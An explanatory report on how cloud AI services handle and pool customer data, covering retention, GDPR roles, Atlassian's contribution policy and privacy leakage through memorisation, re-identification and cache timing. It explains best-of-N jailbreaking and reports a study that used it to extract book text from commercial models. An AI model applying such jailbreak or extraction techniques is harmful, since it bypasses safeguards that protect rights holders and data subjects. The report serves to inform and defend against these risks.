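# Pooled customer data in cloud AI services: consent, purpose and accountability across providers

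## How customer data moves through a cloud AI service

Pooled customer data is data that many customers have stored with one cloud provider and that the provider uses together to support a service it offers to all of them. A cloud service is software that runs on the provider's computers and that customers reach over the internet, such as an email system, an accounting package or a project board. The provider holds the working files of every organisation that has signed up. Once it adds AI features, it can also use those files to build or improve the features.

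Most organisations that want such features rent the AI. Building a model takes large amounts of data, specialised hardware and machine learning expertise, and *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes the growth of "AI as a service" to these requirements. The paper sorts the services by how much control the customer keeps. On an automated training platform, the customer still makes its own model. Through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another), the customer's software sends an input to a ready-made model and gets an output back. In a fully managed service, the provider runs nearly everything. One service can also be built on another. For example, an office worker may use a managed assistant whose maker calls a second company's model, running on a third company's computers. What the worker types may reach all three companies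 or only two, depending on how they have arranged the service.

### A recruitment agency and its candidate

A hypothetical recruitment agency keeps its notes on job candidates in a cloud work tracker, a program for organising tasks and documents. One candidate's file holds her CV, notes from two phone calls, the salary she wants, a remark that she is leaving her job because of a back injury, and an unflattering comment from a former manager. It also holds the fee the agency will charge if a client company hires her. The tracker's AI assistant uses a model from a separate company, the model developer, and the model runs on a cloud host's servers.

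The agency is the customer because it has the contract with the tracker's maker. The candidate and the former manager are data subjects, people whom the data is about. So is the recruiter, whose prompts and clicks the tracker records. The candidate has no contract with any of the technology companies and may never have heard of them.

The agency wants those companies to keep its information confidential, because a rival that learned its fees or shortlist could undercut it. The candidate wants privacy, because she could lose a job offer if any of the companies disclosed her back injury. A leak would hurt both, but their interests differ when the tracker's maker offers a better assistant or a lower price in return for wider use of the files. The agency would benefit, while the candidate would bear much of the risk.

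### Training, inference and the rest

Training uses a body of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so the data influences later outputs. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Inference runs a finished model on an input to produce an output, without changing its parameters. Retrieval finds stored documents relevant to a question, and the software then adds their text to the model's input. Logging records what passed through a system. A log may contain only a time and a user name, or it may include the full text.

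The difference between training and inference matters most for the candidate. If a company trains a model on her file, the file can affect the model's later answers to strangers. If the model only processes the file at inference, its parameters do not change, and the file remains only in whatever copies the companies keep.

### The path of one request

Rovo is a real counterpart of the agency's assistant. It is made by Atlassian, the company behind the work tracker Jira. Atlassian and its suppliers have published their own fairly detailed accounts of what they do with a request, but customers can rarely inspect the systems described.

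Several copies of the candidate's file exist before anyone asks the assistant anything. The original is in the tracker's database, on rented servers, and a backup supplier may hold another copy. The assistant also needs a search index. According to Atlassian's *Rovo is designed for transparency*, Rovo's index holds data from Atlassian's own products and from outside products the customer has connected, along with the permissions that control who can see that data. A document deleted from a connected product disappears from Rovo's results once the index has updated.

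When a recruiter asks for a summary of this candidate's file, the tracker receives the prompt and can record data about how she uses the feature. The software then searches the index and copies the relevant text into the model's input. Rovo follows existing permissions, so a colleague without access to the file would not see its contents in an answer. These permissions don't reduce how much text is copied for the recruiter, so the input may include the back injury, the manager's comment and the client's fee.

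The tracker sends this package out for inference. Atlassian sends each request individually over an encrypted connection, according to its *How Rovo customer data is handled*. Rovo's chat feature uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reaches Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models on its own servers. The agency's tracker uses a model hosted in this way. AWS keeps the models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The model therefore processes the candidate's file without the developer receiving it.

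What the host keeps depends on the model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A company that discards each request immediately cannot see the pattern. The statement in the older AWS help article that Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs no longer holds for these models.

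The table sets out the main arrangements. Information on the host comes from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and information on direct calls comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Route to the model | Prompts and outputs retained by default | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | None | – |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All, for up to 30 days; AWS staff may review flagged items | AWS |
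| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Items that an automated classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Anthropic's own API, Covered Models | All, for 30 days; flagged items for up to two years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own API, other models | None as a rule; flagged items for up to two years | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |

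Customers can often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the operator writes no prompt or output to lasting storage once it has returned the answer. Some data may still be kept under these terms. Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged content, and OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up similar requests. Covered Models are unavailable under zero data retention unless Anthropic makes an exception. Atlassian states that all its outside model suppliers work under zero-retention agreements. A tracker maker that makes such a promise can keep it and use the newest models only if it obtains that exception.

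The tracker's maker makes this choice, not the agency, because the maker holds the AWS account. On Bedrock, the account holder must switch on a mode called "aws_review" before it can call Fable 5 at all. Unless the maker tells the agency, it will not learn that a host now keeps its candidates' notes for a month.

The answer returns to the tracker and appears on the recruiter's screen. Atlassian keeps Rovo's chat history for 30 days so that users can return to it, and separately retains prompts and responses for 30 days for safety and security. The tracker's maker can also create its own log. According to *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, Barking Iguana's study notes on AWS, Bedrock leaves full logging off by default, but a customer that turns it on gets complete prompts and outputs in its own storage, where one of the two destinations keeps them indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. The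 recruiter then pastes the summary into the candidate's file, where it remains as long as the file does and is indexed for the next request.

Nobody has trained a model at any point along this path. OpenAI has not trained on data from its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic commits to asking for express permission first. The tracker's maker is better placed to pool data than the well-known model developer at the end of the chain, where public worry tends to focus. The maker holds the original files of all its customers, so it doesn't have to wait for a request to pass through. Atlassian, for example, may fine-tune open-source models inside its own infrastructure on customer metadata that it has de-identified and aggregated, subject to each customer's settings.

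### Controllers, processors and legal grounds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties to each company according to its role. Article 4 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A job title, an employer and a back injury may together be enough to identify someone without a name. "Processing" covers practically anything done with such data, including storing, consulting and erasing it. The Regulation protects people, not companies, so the agency must rely on its contracts and trade secret law to protect its fee.

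A controller "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, which means it decides why and how personal data is processed. A processor processes that data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's instructions. A subprocessor is another company that a processor hires to do part of the work. For the summary request, the agency is the controller, the tracker's maker is its processor, and the cloud host is a subprocessor. The model developer's role depends on how the request reaches the model. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for calls to its own API, and names the cloud provider as the processor for calls through Bedrock.

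Real chains are longer than the agency's. Atlassian (2026) lists more than two dozen outside companies as subprocessors, including suppliers of backup, email delivery, speech transcription and customer support, though no single product uses all of them. Four supply generative AI for products with Rovo switched on: AWS through Bedrock, Google, OpenAI and a firm called Typesafe AI. Anthropic's models process some of the requests, but Anthropic isn't on the list because AWS runs the models.

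A controller also needs one of the six legal grounds that the GDPR accepts for processing personal data. The best known is consent. Another is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if a balancing test favours the controller. A processor that stays within its instructions relies on the controller's ground, but it needs a separate ground once it processes the data for its own purposes.

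The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, holds in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) that a company's role depends on what it actually does, whatever its contract calls it. A processor that begins to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing, and authorities may penalise it for exceeding its instructions. A company can be a controller without having access to the data. Two companies that make decisions about the processing together can be joint controllers.

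The test applies to each use of the data separately, so one company can be both a controller and a processor at once. In its *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, the law firm Elvinger Hoss expects this to be usual. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), encountered it when auditing makers of recruitment software between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a provider that trains a bespoke tool for one recruiter, on that recruiter's instructions, may be a processor. A provider that uses the same candidates' data to develop a central model for all its recruiters is a controller for that work. The auditors found that several providers had wrongly labelled themselves processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters. The audits did not cover generative AI tools such as chatbots,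 but the reasoning does not depend on the type of model. The maker of the agency's tracker is therefore a processor when it summarises the candidate's file, but would be a controller if it trained a shared model on that file.

Cloud hosts can also act as both processor and controller. AWS does not use Bedrock inputs to train models, but according to its *AI services opt-out policies*, some of its other AI services may store customer content and use it to improve the services, including by training models, unless the customer opts out. Under the EDPB's test, that improvement looks like AWS's own purpose. Bedrock's review mode is harder to classify because AWS words the setting as the customer's instruction to retain the data, but the model developer demands the review.

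American law has no single equivalent of the processor. The nearest terms are "service provider" in California's consumer privacy statute and "business associate" in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In the California statute's original wording, as quoted by Spirion, a service provider processes information on behalf of a business under a written contract. Business associates include cloud providers that hold electronic health information for a hospital or insurer, according to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016).

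Suppose the tracker's maker decides to train a new assistant on all its customers' notes. Someone must have the right to agree to that, and it is unclear whether the agency can do so for a candidate who has never dealt with the maker. She gave her details to find a job, so it is also unclear whether that purpose covers improving software. And if the new assistant later reveals her injury to a stranger, or the client's fee to a rival agency, which company in the chain is responsible for the harm?

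## What counts as data pooling

Pooling means using many customers' data together for a service offered to all of them. A practical test is whether one customer's data can change what another customer gets. Storing the data in one place isn't pooling by itself, because cloud providers routinely keep thousands of customers' files in a single database and use permissions to separate them. Sharing a model isn't enough either, since a trained model that is no longer being updated can serve thousands of customers without using one customer's data to answer another.

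### Five uses of customer data

By this test, inference on one customer's data, such as the recruiter's request for a summary, isn't pooling, because it doesn't change the answers another agency later gets from the same model.

Adapting a model for one customer goes further, because the data influences later outputs. The tracker's maker might fine-tune a copy of a model on the agency's old notes so that it drafts new ones in the same style. If only the agency can use that copy, the maker hasn't pooled any data. A detail from the candidate's file could still turn up in a draft that another recruiter at the agency reads, which may leave her worse off, but the detail would stay inside the agency.

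Keeping logs to detect abuse is harder to classify. A host that stores prompts for 30 days and checks each customer's prompts separately for signs of an attack isn't combining anyone's data. If it then uses suspicious prompts from many customers to improve a detector that screens everyone's requests, it is pooling them. Cohere, a model developer, removes customer identifiers from flagged prompts, then aggregates the prompts and uses them to improve its safety detection, according to *Opt out from training data use*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them.

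Extracting statistics or common phrases across customers is pooling even if the provider trains no model. The tracker's maker might count how many customers search for "notice period" and then suggest the phrase to all of them. An employee can at least read the resulting list and remove any entry that reveals too much.

Nobody can check a model's parameters in that way, so training a shared model on customers' content raises the most concern. Text from many customers changes one set of parameters, and every customer then uses the resulting model. Providers can also train models on extracted data. Atlassian, for instance, may train its search models on keywords that are common across its customers' searches.

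Confusion between logging and training has already affected which models companies allow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published on 14 September 2026, summarises a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. Some large customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had demanded assurances about their data or limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. They feared that the developers would train on their intellectual property. The article traces these concerns to the retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June, which covers logging, not training. The report is therefore evidence that customers distrust the developers, not that the developers trained on their data.

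The distrust has some basis. A developer that keeps prompts for a month could train on them if it broke or changed its terms, which it could not do if it had discarded them. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect metadata about how corporate customers use their products. Anthropic says its metadata is aggregated, anonymised and not used for training, and OpenAI says it collects metadata to understand how customers use its services. Even if both descriptions are accurate, the companies appear to be extracting statistics across customers, which a promise not to train does not rule out.

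### Atlassian's change of policy

Terms can change, as Atlassian's did in 2026. In the AI terms that took effect on 7 October 2025, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use what customers entered into its AI features, or the answers they received, to improve those features across customers. It used each customer's content only to improve the service for that customer, for example by finding similar documents within one account to improve search results. On 17 August 2026 it began using customer data, including prompts and answers from its Rovo chat feature, to improve its products for everyone. In the data processing addendum of the same date (Atlassian, 2026), one clause covers improving the products "for Customer only" and another covers improving them "generally".

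Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data into metadata and in-app data. In-app data is what users write: the titles and text of pages, the descriptions and comments on work items, and the names they give to their own statuses and workflows. Metadata ordinarily means data about data, such as a document's size or date, but Atlassian's category is wider and has two parts:

- Content attributes are scores, labels and numbers derived from the content. Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* gives as examples a page's readability score, the similarity between two pages, a label such as "sales work item", and the end date that a team enters for a phase of work.
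- Common patterns are words, phrases and topics that recur across many customers. Atlassian takes them from search queries and results, Rovo chats and customers' own configurations, and it leaves out rare items that may be unique to one customer. "Vacation policy" is one of its examples.

Atlassian promises to de-identify and aggregate both kinds of data before using them for all customers. It removes details that directly identify people, such as names and email addresses, though how well this protects anyone is a separate question.

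If the agency's tracker had the same policy, the candidate's CV, the notes from her phone calls and the remark about her back would all be in-app data. The tracker's maker could also derive metadata from them, such as a label marking the file as a recruitment task. Atlassian excludes content attributes that reveal health, location, workforce or financial data, so under its policy the maker could not pool a label reading "back injury". Atlassian's description of in-app data has no similar exclusion. The recruiter's questions to the assistant would enter the common patterns only if many other customers asked similar questions.

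What a customer contributes depends on the most expensive plan active in its organisation:

| Highest active plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, with no way to turn it off | On, but an administrator can turn it off |
| Premium | On, with no way to turn it off | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |
| Enterprise | On, but an administrator can turn it off | Off, but an administrator can turn it on |

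Some press accounts confuse the two columns. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying users could opt out. That is true of metadata, but every customer can opt out of contributing in-app data. The headline also wrongly implies that Enterprise customers' data is excluded by default, when they contribute metadata until an administrator stops it.

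Administrators could easily miss several details of these settings. Turning off Atlassian's AI features does not stop data contribution, because the two controls are independent. According to Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*, administrators can exclude particular apps, connected products or "spaces" (areas within an app). Atlassian waits 30 days before using data from a newly added app, but there is no such delay for a new space in an existing app. An agency that left contribution on and excluded its candidate files by space would therefore have to exclude each new space that held them. Trials count as active plans, so a Premium trial of a single app sets the default for in-app data to off across the organisation. An Enterprise customer that moves to a cheaper plan loses control over whether it contributes metadata, after notice and 30 days to review the new settings.

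Atlassian takes no data from organisations set up for compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, from those associated with a government entity, or from certain financial services customers. It also excludes Data Center products, which customers run themselves, and its separate Government Cloud and Isolated Cloud. Schools and universities are not exempt, even if a government runs them. The agency would not be exempt either, even though it holds a note about an injury, because the exclusions depend on the type of customer, not the sensitivity of a file. For now, Atlassian also takes no data from apps without contribution settings, such as Trello and Loom, but it plans to notify customers when those apps get the settings.

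When a customer opts out, or deletes an app or site, Atlassian promises to remove the in-app data from its improvement datasets within 30 days and the metadata within 90, and to retrain any models previously trained on that data. The FAQs set no deadline for the retraining. The supporting documentation is narrower than the FAQs and applies the 90-day limit only to content attributes. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* allows the company to keep common patterns, and other data no longer associated with individual customers, for up to seven years. Once Atlassian has removed the association between contributed in-app data and a customer, it cannot apply that customer's choice of storage region to the data. On a Standard plan, the agency could start removing its metadata only by deleting the app or site.

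The policy took effect in August, as scheduled. Atlassian had made the settings available to all affected customers by 19 May, which left them 90 days to make changes. In November, Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* confirmed the August start and listed the same defaults and opt-outs. On 5 December, the FAQs still described the policy as in force. Atlassian revised its main customer agreement on 1 October, but ConductAtlas found that the revision added terms for usage-based products and removed no sentences. Under that agreement, Atlassian (2026) makes the customer responsible for obtaining every consent that its use of the data requires.

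The number of customers who contribute data is uncertain. Atlassian (2026) reported more than 350,000 customers in August, and *We need to talk about data protection, Atlassian*, by the Atlassian partner honicon, put the number affected at about 300,000. Both figures are at best upper limits, because some customers fall under an exclusion or have turned contribution off. Most customers are small, since only 55,913, or about one in six of the August total, paid more than $10,000 a year for Atlassian's cloud products at the end of March 2026. Few of the smaller customers are likely to have an Enterprise plan, so most of Atlassian's cloud customers probably cannot withhold their metadata.

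### AWS, Vercel and Cohere

Pooling by default is common well beyond Atlassian. ConductAtlas counts clauses of a similar type at 273 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The type is broad enough to include Zoom's use of anonymised aggregate data and Cloudflare's use of network data, so the count does not show that 273 companies train models on their customers' content.

By default, AWS uses customers' content to improve some of its AI services, though not Bedrock, and may store that content outside the region where they use the service. A European company that chose a European region to keep its data there might therefore have copies stored elsewhere. It can prevent this with an opt-out policy, either for a single service or for all the services that support opting out. If the agency's tracker relied on such a service, for example to transcribe speech, the choice to opt out would again belong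 to the tracker's maker.

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. Under its *Updates to Terms of Service*, it may use customers' code and their chats with its AI agent to improve its own models, and may share them with outside model developers. The data also includes build errors, technical records of deployments and aggregate traffic figures. Vercel first removes personal information, passwords for connected services and other sensitive content. If developers had not opted out by 31 March 2026, an outside company may already hold their code, and Vercel warns that it cannot reverse past sharing.

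Vercel's opt-out covers only model training. Hobby and Pro customers cannot stop Vercel from using their data to improve its products in other ways, so those who switch off "AI training" may still be contributing to a pool. Vercel never uses Enterprise customers' data to improve its products.

Cohere's terms, as ConductAtlas captured them on 6 October 2026, let customers of its hosted platform opt out of training at any time through a dashboard setting. The wording implies that Cohere may train on customers' prompts and outputs until they opt out.

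| Provider | Data it may pool | Default | After an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Metadata and in-app data | Depends on the plan | Removal within 30 or 90 days, then retraining; common patterns may stay for seven years |
| AWS (some AI services) | Content that customers process with the service | On | AWS deletes copies it stored for improvement |
| Vercel | Code, agent chats and technical records | On for Hobby and Pro trials, off for paid Pro and Enterprise | No further training or sharing; past sharing stands |
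| Cohere | Prompts and outputs | Apparently on | No training on them; logs normally last 30 days, whether or not the customer opts out |

Of the terms in this group, only Atlassian's include a promise to retrain models. AWS's promise covers the stored copies, so it is unclear what happens to a model already trained on them.

### Federated learning

Some techniques let companies combine what they learn from their data without gathering the data in one place, which makes these techniques a good test of the definition of data pooling. In federated learning, a central server sends a copy of a model to each participant. Each participant trains its copy on its own files and returns the parameters, but not the files. The server averages the parameters, weighting each participant by its share of the training examples, and sends the new model out for another round. If participant k has n_k examples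 out of n in total and returns the parameters w_k, the new model is the sum of (n_k / n) × w_k over all participants.

Suppose two agencies train a model with a single parameter. Agency A trains on its 100 files and gets a value of 0.8, while Agency B trains on its 300 files and gets 0.4. A server computes the weighted average, (100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.5, and sends it to both. Agency A would have had 0.8 if it had trained alone, so B's files changed A's result. This counts as pooling even though no files moved between the agencies or to the server.

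Adding a technique called secure aggregation hides even the individual contributions from the server. The two agencies agree on a random number, say 7. A sends 80 + 7 and B sends 120 − 7. The server receives 87 and 113, neither of which is a true value, but their sum is still 200 and the average is still 0.5, so the shared model is exactly the same. With only two participants, each could work out the other's figure from the result, so real systems need many more.

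The slogan "the data never leaves" is accurate about the files, but the candidate's file has still helped to shape a model that strangers use, and a model or its updates can sometimes reveal details of the data behind them. She might object to either. Federated learning removes the central copy that a thief could steal, and a participant can stop contributing by disconnecting. These benefits matter most when the data sits on phones or in separate hospitals, and less in a cloud work tracker, whose maker already holds every customer's files on servers it rents.

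### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a hard case for the definition because the data moves to the host, but the host cannot read it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. A program normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator with enough control over the machine could then read it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The program inside that protected area can work on the data, while the host's staff and the rest of its software can access only the encrypted form.

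The customer also needs to know which program is running there. Before the customer releases any data, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the customer has approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the software sends the key that unlocks the data. This procedure is called remote attestation. The customer must then trust the chipmaker and the program's author instead of the host, and that trust can be misplaced. Researchers have broken several such designs, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of operations.

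Whether this is pooling depends on what the approved program does. If it summarises the candidate's file and returns the summary to the agency, it performs inference for one customer. If it uses the files of a thousand agencies to produce a recruitment model for all of them, the maker has pooled the data, even though nobody at the host or the maker has read any of it. Attestation can prove which program ran, but not that the agencies, let alone the candidates, had agreed to what the program does.

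### What pooling offers, and to whom

The simplest benefit is better search. A search engine that uses queries from thousands of organisations can learn that people who type "holiday allowance" often open a page titled "vacation policy". Atlassian gives the example of a user who asks its assistant, Rovo, what "ML" stands for. With pooled in-app data, Rovo could answer "machine learning" for a software company and "maximum load" for a manufacturer. Atlassian's *Shareholder Letter Q3 FY26* summarises the commercial logic for investors as "more teams = more context = smarter AI".

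Pooling also helps with rare events. Imagine a fault that follows one software change in 10,000. A customer that makes 500 changes a year would meet it about once in 20 years, too rarely to learn from it. Ten thousand such customers would together meet it about 500 times a year, which is enough to find a cause and warn the next customer. Atlassian hopes to use metadata in a similar way, to diagnose incidents and prevent new ones.

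The main safeguard for common patterns conflicts with this benefit. Atlassian leaves out data that is infrequent and may be unique to one customer. This protects the agency's unusual client, but it would also remove a fault that only a handful of customers had seen. A provider that wants to learn from the rarest events has to keep the data that is easiest to trace to its source.

In principle, small customers have the most to gain from pooling. A bank with 50,000 employees may have enough documents to adapt a model for itself, but an agency with a dozen recruiters does not, and without pooling it would get a generic assistant. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* describes the policy as part of a wider trend, with software vendors increasingly regarding data from real workplace use as essential to improving their AI. The size of the gains is much less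 clear. Atlassian's FAQs give examples but no measurements, and some of the examples are slight. In one, Rovo might offer to create a work item instead of asking whether the user needs help with anything.

The agency's rivals would share any gains. Suppose the agency has spent years refining how it screens candidates, and has built those steps into the tracker as a custom workflow. If the tracker's maker learns from that workflow which next steps work well, it can suggest them to every competitor on the platform. Removing names would not prevent this, because the valuable part is the method. Atlassian's contract defines de-identified and aggregated data as data that cannot reasonably be linked to an individual data subject. On paper, that definition protects the candidate, but it would not by itself protect the agency's method or its client's fee, which need not identify anyone. The frequency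 filter gives some protection, but Atlassian describes it for the phrases and topics it extracts, not for every use of in-app data.

Giving customers on cheaper plans less choice is harder to defend. At Atlassian, customers on Free and Standard plans contribute their content unless someone opts out, and they can't opt out of contributing metadata. Enterprise customers contribute no content by default and can opt out of both. Vercel's plans follow the same pattern, including hobbyists and excluding large companies. honicon objects that "data protection must not be a premium feature". A provider could reply that users of a free plan provide data instead of paying, but that doesn't explain Atlassian's Standard plan, which customers pay for.

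Large customers can also benefit without contributing, because an Enterprise customer that turns both settings off still gets a search engine trained on other customers' data. If many do so, the pool will consist mostly of small organisations' content, and a model trained on it may suit large ones less well. The smallest customers are also the least likely to employ someone to read notices about data settings, so they are more likely to keep the default than a bank with a legal department is.

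## What pooled data and trained models can reveal

Information can leak from a pool in two ways. Someone may obtain the pooled data and work out whom it describes, or may extract details from a model or service built on the data. Providers usually respond to the first risk by altering the data before they pool it. Atlassian, for example, promises to de-identify and aggregate it. How well this protects the candidate depends on how much of her file remains after the changes.

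### One note in four forms

Suppose the agency's note reads, "Jana Novak, tidal turbine engineer at Hartwell Marine in Orkney, wants £62,000, leaving because of a back injury." The tracker's maker could pool this information in any of four forms.

| Form | What the pool contains | What still points to her |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous | "Candidate 4071, tidal turbine engineer at Hartwell Marine in Orkney, wants £62,000, leaving because of a back injury" | A separate list that matches 4071 to her name, and also her job and employer |
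| De-identified | "Tidal turbine engineer in Orkney, wants about £60,000, leaving because of a back injury" | The combination of an unusual job and a small place |
| Aggregated | "31 of 1,200 engineers gave an injury as their reason for leaving" | Nothing in the figure itself, but a second figure may expose her |
| Anonymous | "Some engineers change jobs because of injuries" | Nothing that anyone is reasonably likely to be able to use |

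The first three terms describe what someone did to the data, while "anonymous" describes a result. A provider therefore can't show that data is anonymous just by deleting names. It has to check whether anyone could still identify the people in the data.

Aggregated figures can fail this check even though they contain no individual records. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a company that publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can subtract to learn that the sixth earns €70,000. Subtraction would also reveal the candidate's injury if the tracker's maker published a daily count of injured engineers and it rose from 31 to 32 on the day she registered.

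### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters determine how probable each possible next token is. Training adjusts the parameters to make the training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how recruiters phrase their notes, but for some passages it assigns a very high probability to one exact continuation. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term extraction for getting the model to output a memorised passage.

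*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for extraction, which gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. Extraction succeeds if the model produces the other 50 word for word. A former colleague of Jana Novak would know enough to try a shorter version of this test. They could enter "Jana Novak, tidal turbine engineer at Hartwell Marine in Orkney, wants" and see whether the model supplied her salary and her injury.

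Most studies have counted only exact matches, so they can miss leaks. If the model wrote "quitting due to a bad back", an exact-match test would record no extraction, even though the wording reveals essentially the same information about the candidate. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) addresses this limitation.

The test can also produce false positives. A capable model will repeat any text in its prompt, and it may guess a predictable ending without having seen it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore calls for running the same procedure on similar text that was never in the training data. If the model also gives a salary of £62,000 for an invented turbine engineer, it has probably learned what such engineers earn, and the candidate's file may have contributed nothing.

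*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a stricter definition, counterfactual memorisation. The tester trains many models on different subsets of the data. For a given example, the tester then compares the average performance of the models that saw it with that of the models that didn't. Suppose the models trained on the candidate's note complete it correctly 40% of the time and the others 5%. The difference, 35 percentage points, is the effect of having her note in the data. She would want to know this effect, but measuring it requires training many models.

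*Extracting books from production language models* tested whether safeguards in commercial products prevent the extraction of training text. The researchers gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue, using best-of-N jailbreaking when a model refused the first request. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 76.8% of the text near-verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak, and 95.8% from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 took much longer to jailbreak and eventually refused to continue, after 4.0%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the experiment shows that training text can still be recoverable from a product released with safeguards.

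Text from a bestseller is easy to extract from a model because copies and quotations of it recur throughout the training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that memorisation consistently increases with the size of the model and with how often a passage is repeated. A note that appears once in a large pool is at much lower risk than a novel, but some of the earliest attacks recovered hundreds of exact sequences, including rare and sensitive ones. The review also reports that, among similar languages, those with less training data are memorised more, so an agency that writes its notes in such a language may be more exposed.

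People also repeat text when they use work software. The recruiter pastes the assistant's summary into the candidate's file, a colleague copies it into an email to the client, and the next summary draws on both. Fine-tuning may then go through the whole collection several times. Removing duplicates before training is an easy precaution, although copies with slightly different wording are harder to find.

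Membership inference aims only to establish whether a particular text or person was in the training data. The attacker typically compares the probability the model assigns to the text with that of similar text it wasn't trained on. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* uses the technique to discard generated passages that the model probably made up. Membership inference can also do harm by itself. In the EDPB's example, someone infers that a man called Alex was in a dataset built from a rowing club's records, and so learns that he is a member of the club. If the dataset came from recruitment agencies, a candidate's current employer could learn that she is looking for another job.

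### Re-identifying text with language models

Anyone who obtains the de-identified note can read it and search for the person, without attacking a model. The main protection used to be that each search took hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search by an agent, a language model with access to the internet. The agent re-identified users of the forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles, and participants in a set of research interviews from the conversations alone, with high precision. The paper compares this to hours of work by a dedicated human investigator.

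They also built a version that can match people across two large collections of text. A model first extracts details relevant to identity, such as a profession or a city. The program then turns these details into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses them to find likely matches in the other collection. A model then compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. The researchers tested this on three sets of people whose identities they could check: Hacker News users with LinkedIn profiles, people active in different film communities on Reddit, and Reddit users whose posting histories the researchers had split in two.

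At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. For 100 people who all had a match, it would propose about 76 names and get 68 right. The best method without a language model found almost nobody at the same precision. This attack works on ordinary prose, while earlier ones, such as a well-known attack on film ratings released by Netflix, needed structured data in matching columns.

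These results don't transfer directly to the candidate's note. Forum users leave years of posts, and the Hacker News users in the test had linked their two profiles themselves, which suggests they weren't trying very hard to hide. One de-identified sentence contains far less information. But "tidal turbine engineer in Orkney" might fit only a few dozen people, many with a public profile, and a full file with a CV and two phone calls would quickly narrow the list. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, including the work of gathering public information from several sources.

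### Leakage without training

A provider that never trains on customers' data can still leak some of it through the systems that answer requests. Prompt caching is the best-documented case. A model processes a prompt from beginning to end, and the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the response. An unusually fast answer suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

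Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers for caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. From another, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the answer. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for new prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets would have the same distribution. They reported caching only if a difference at least as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

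The test detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users. OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as both companies had documented. The test detected no caching for the model on Amazon Bedrock, the kind of host that the agency's tracker uses.

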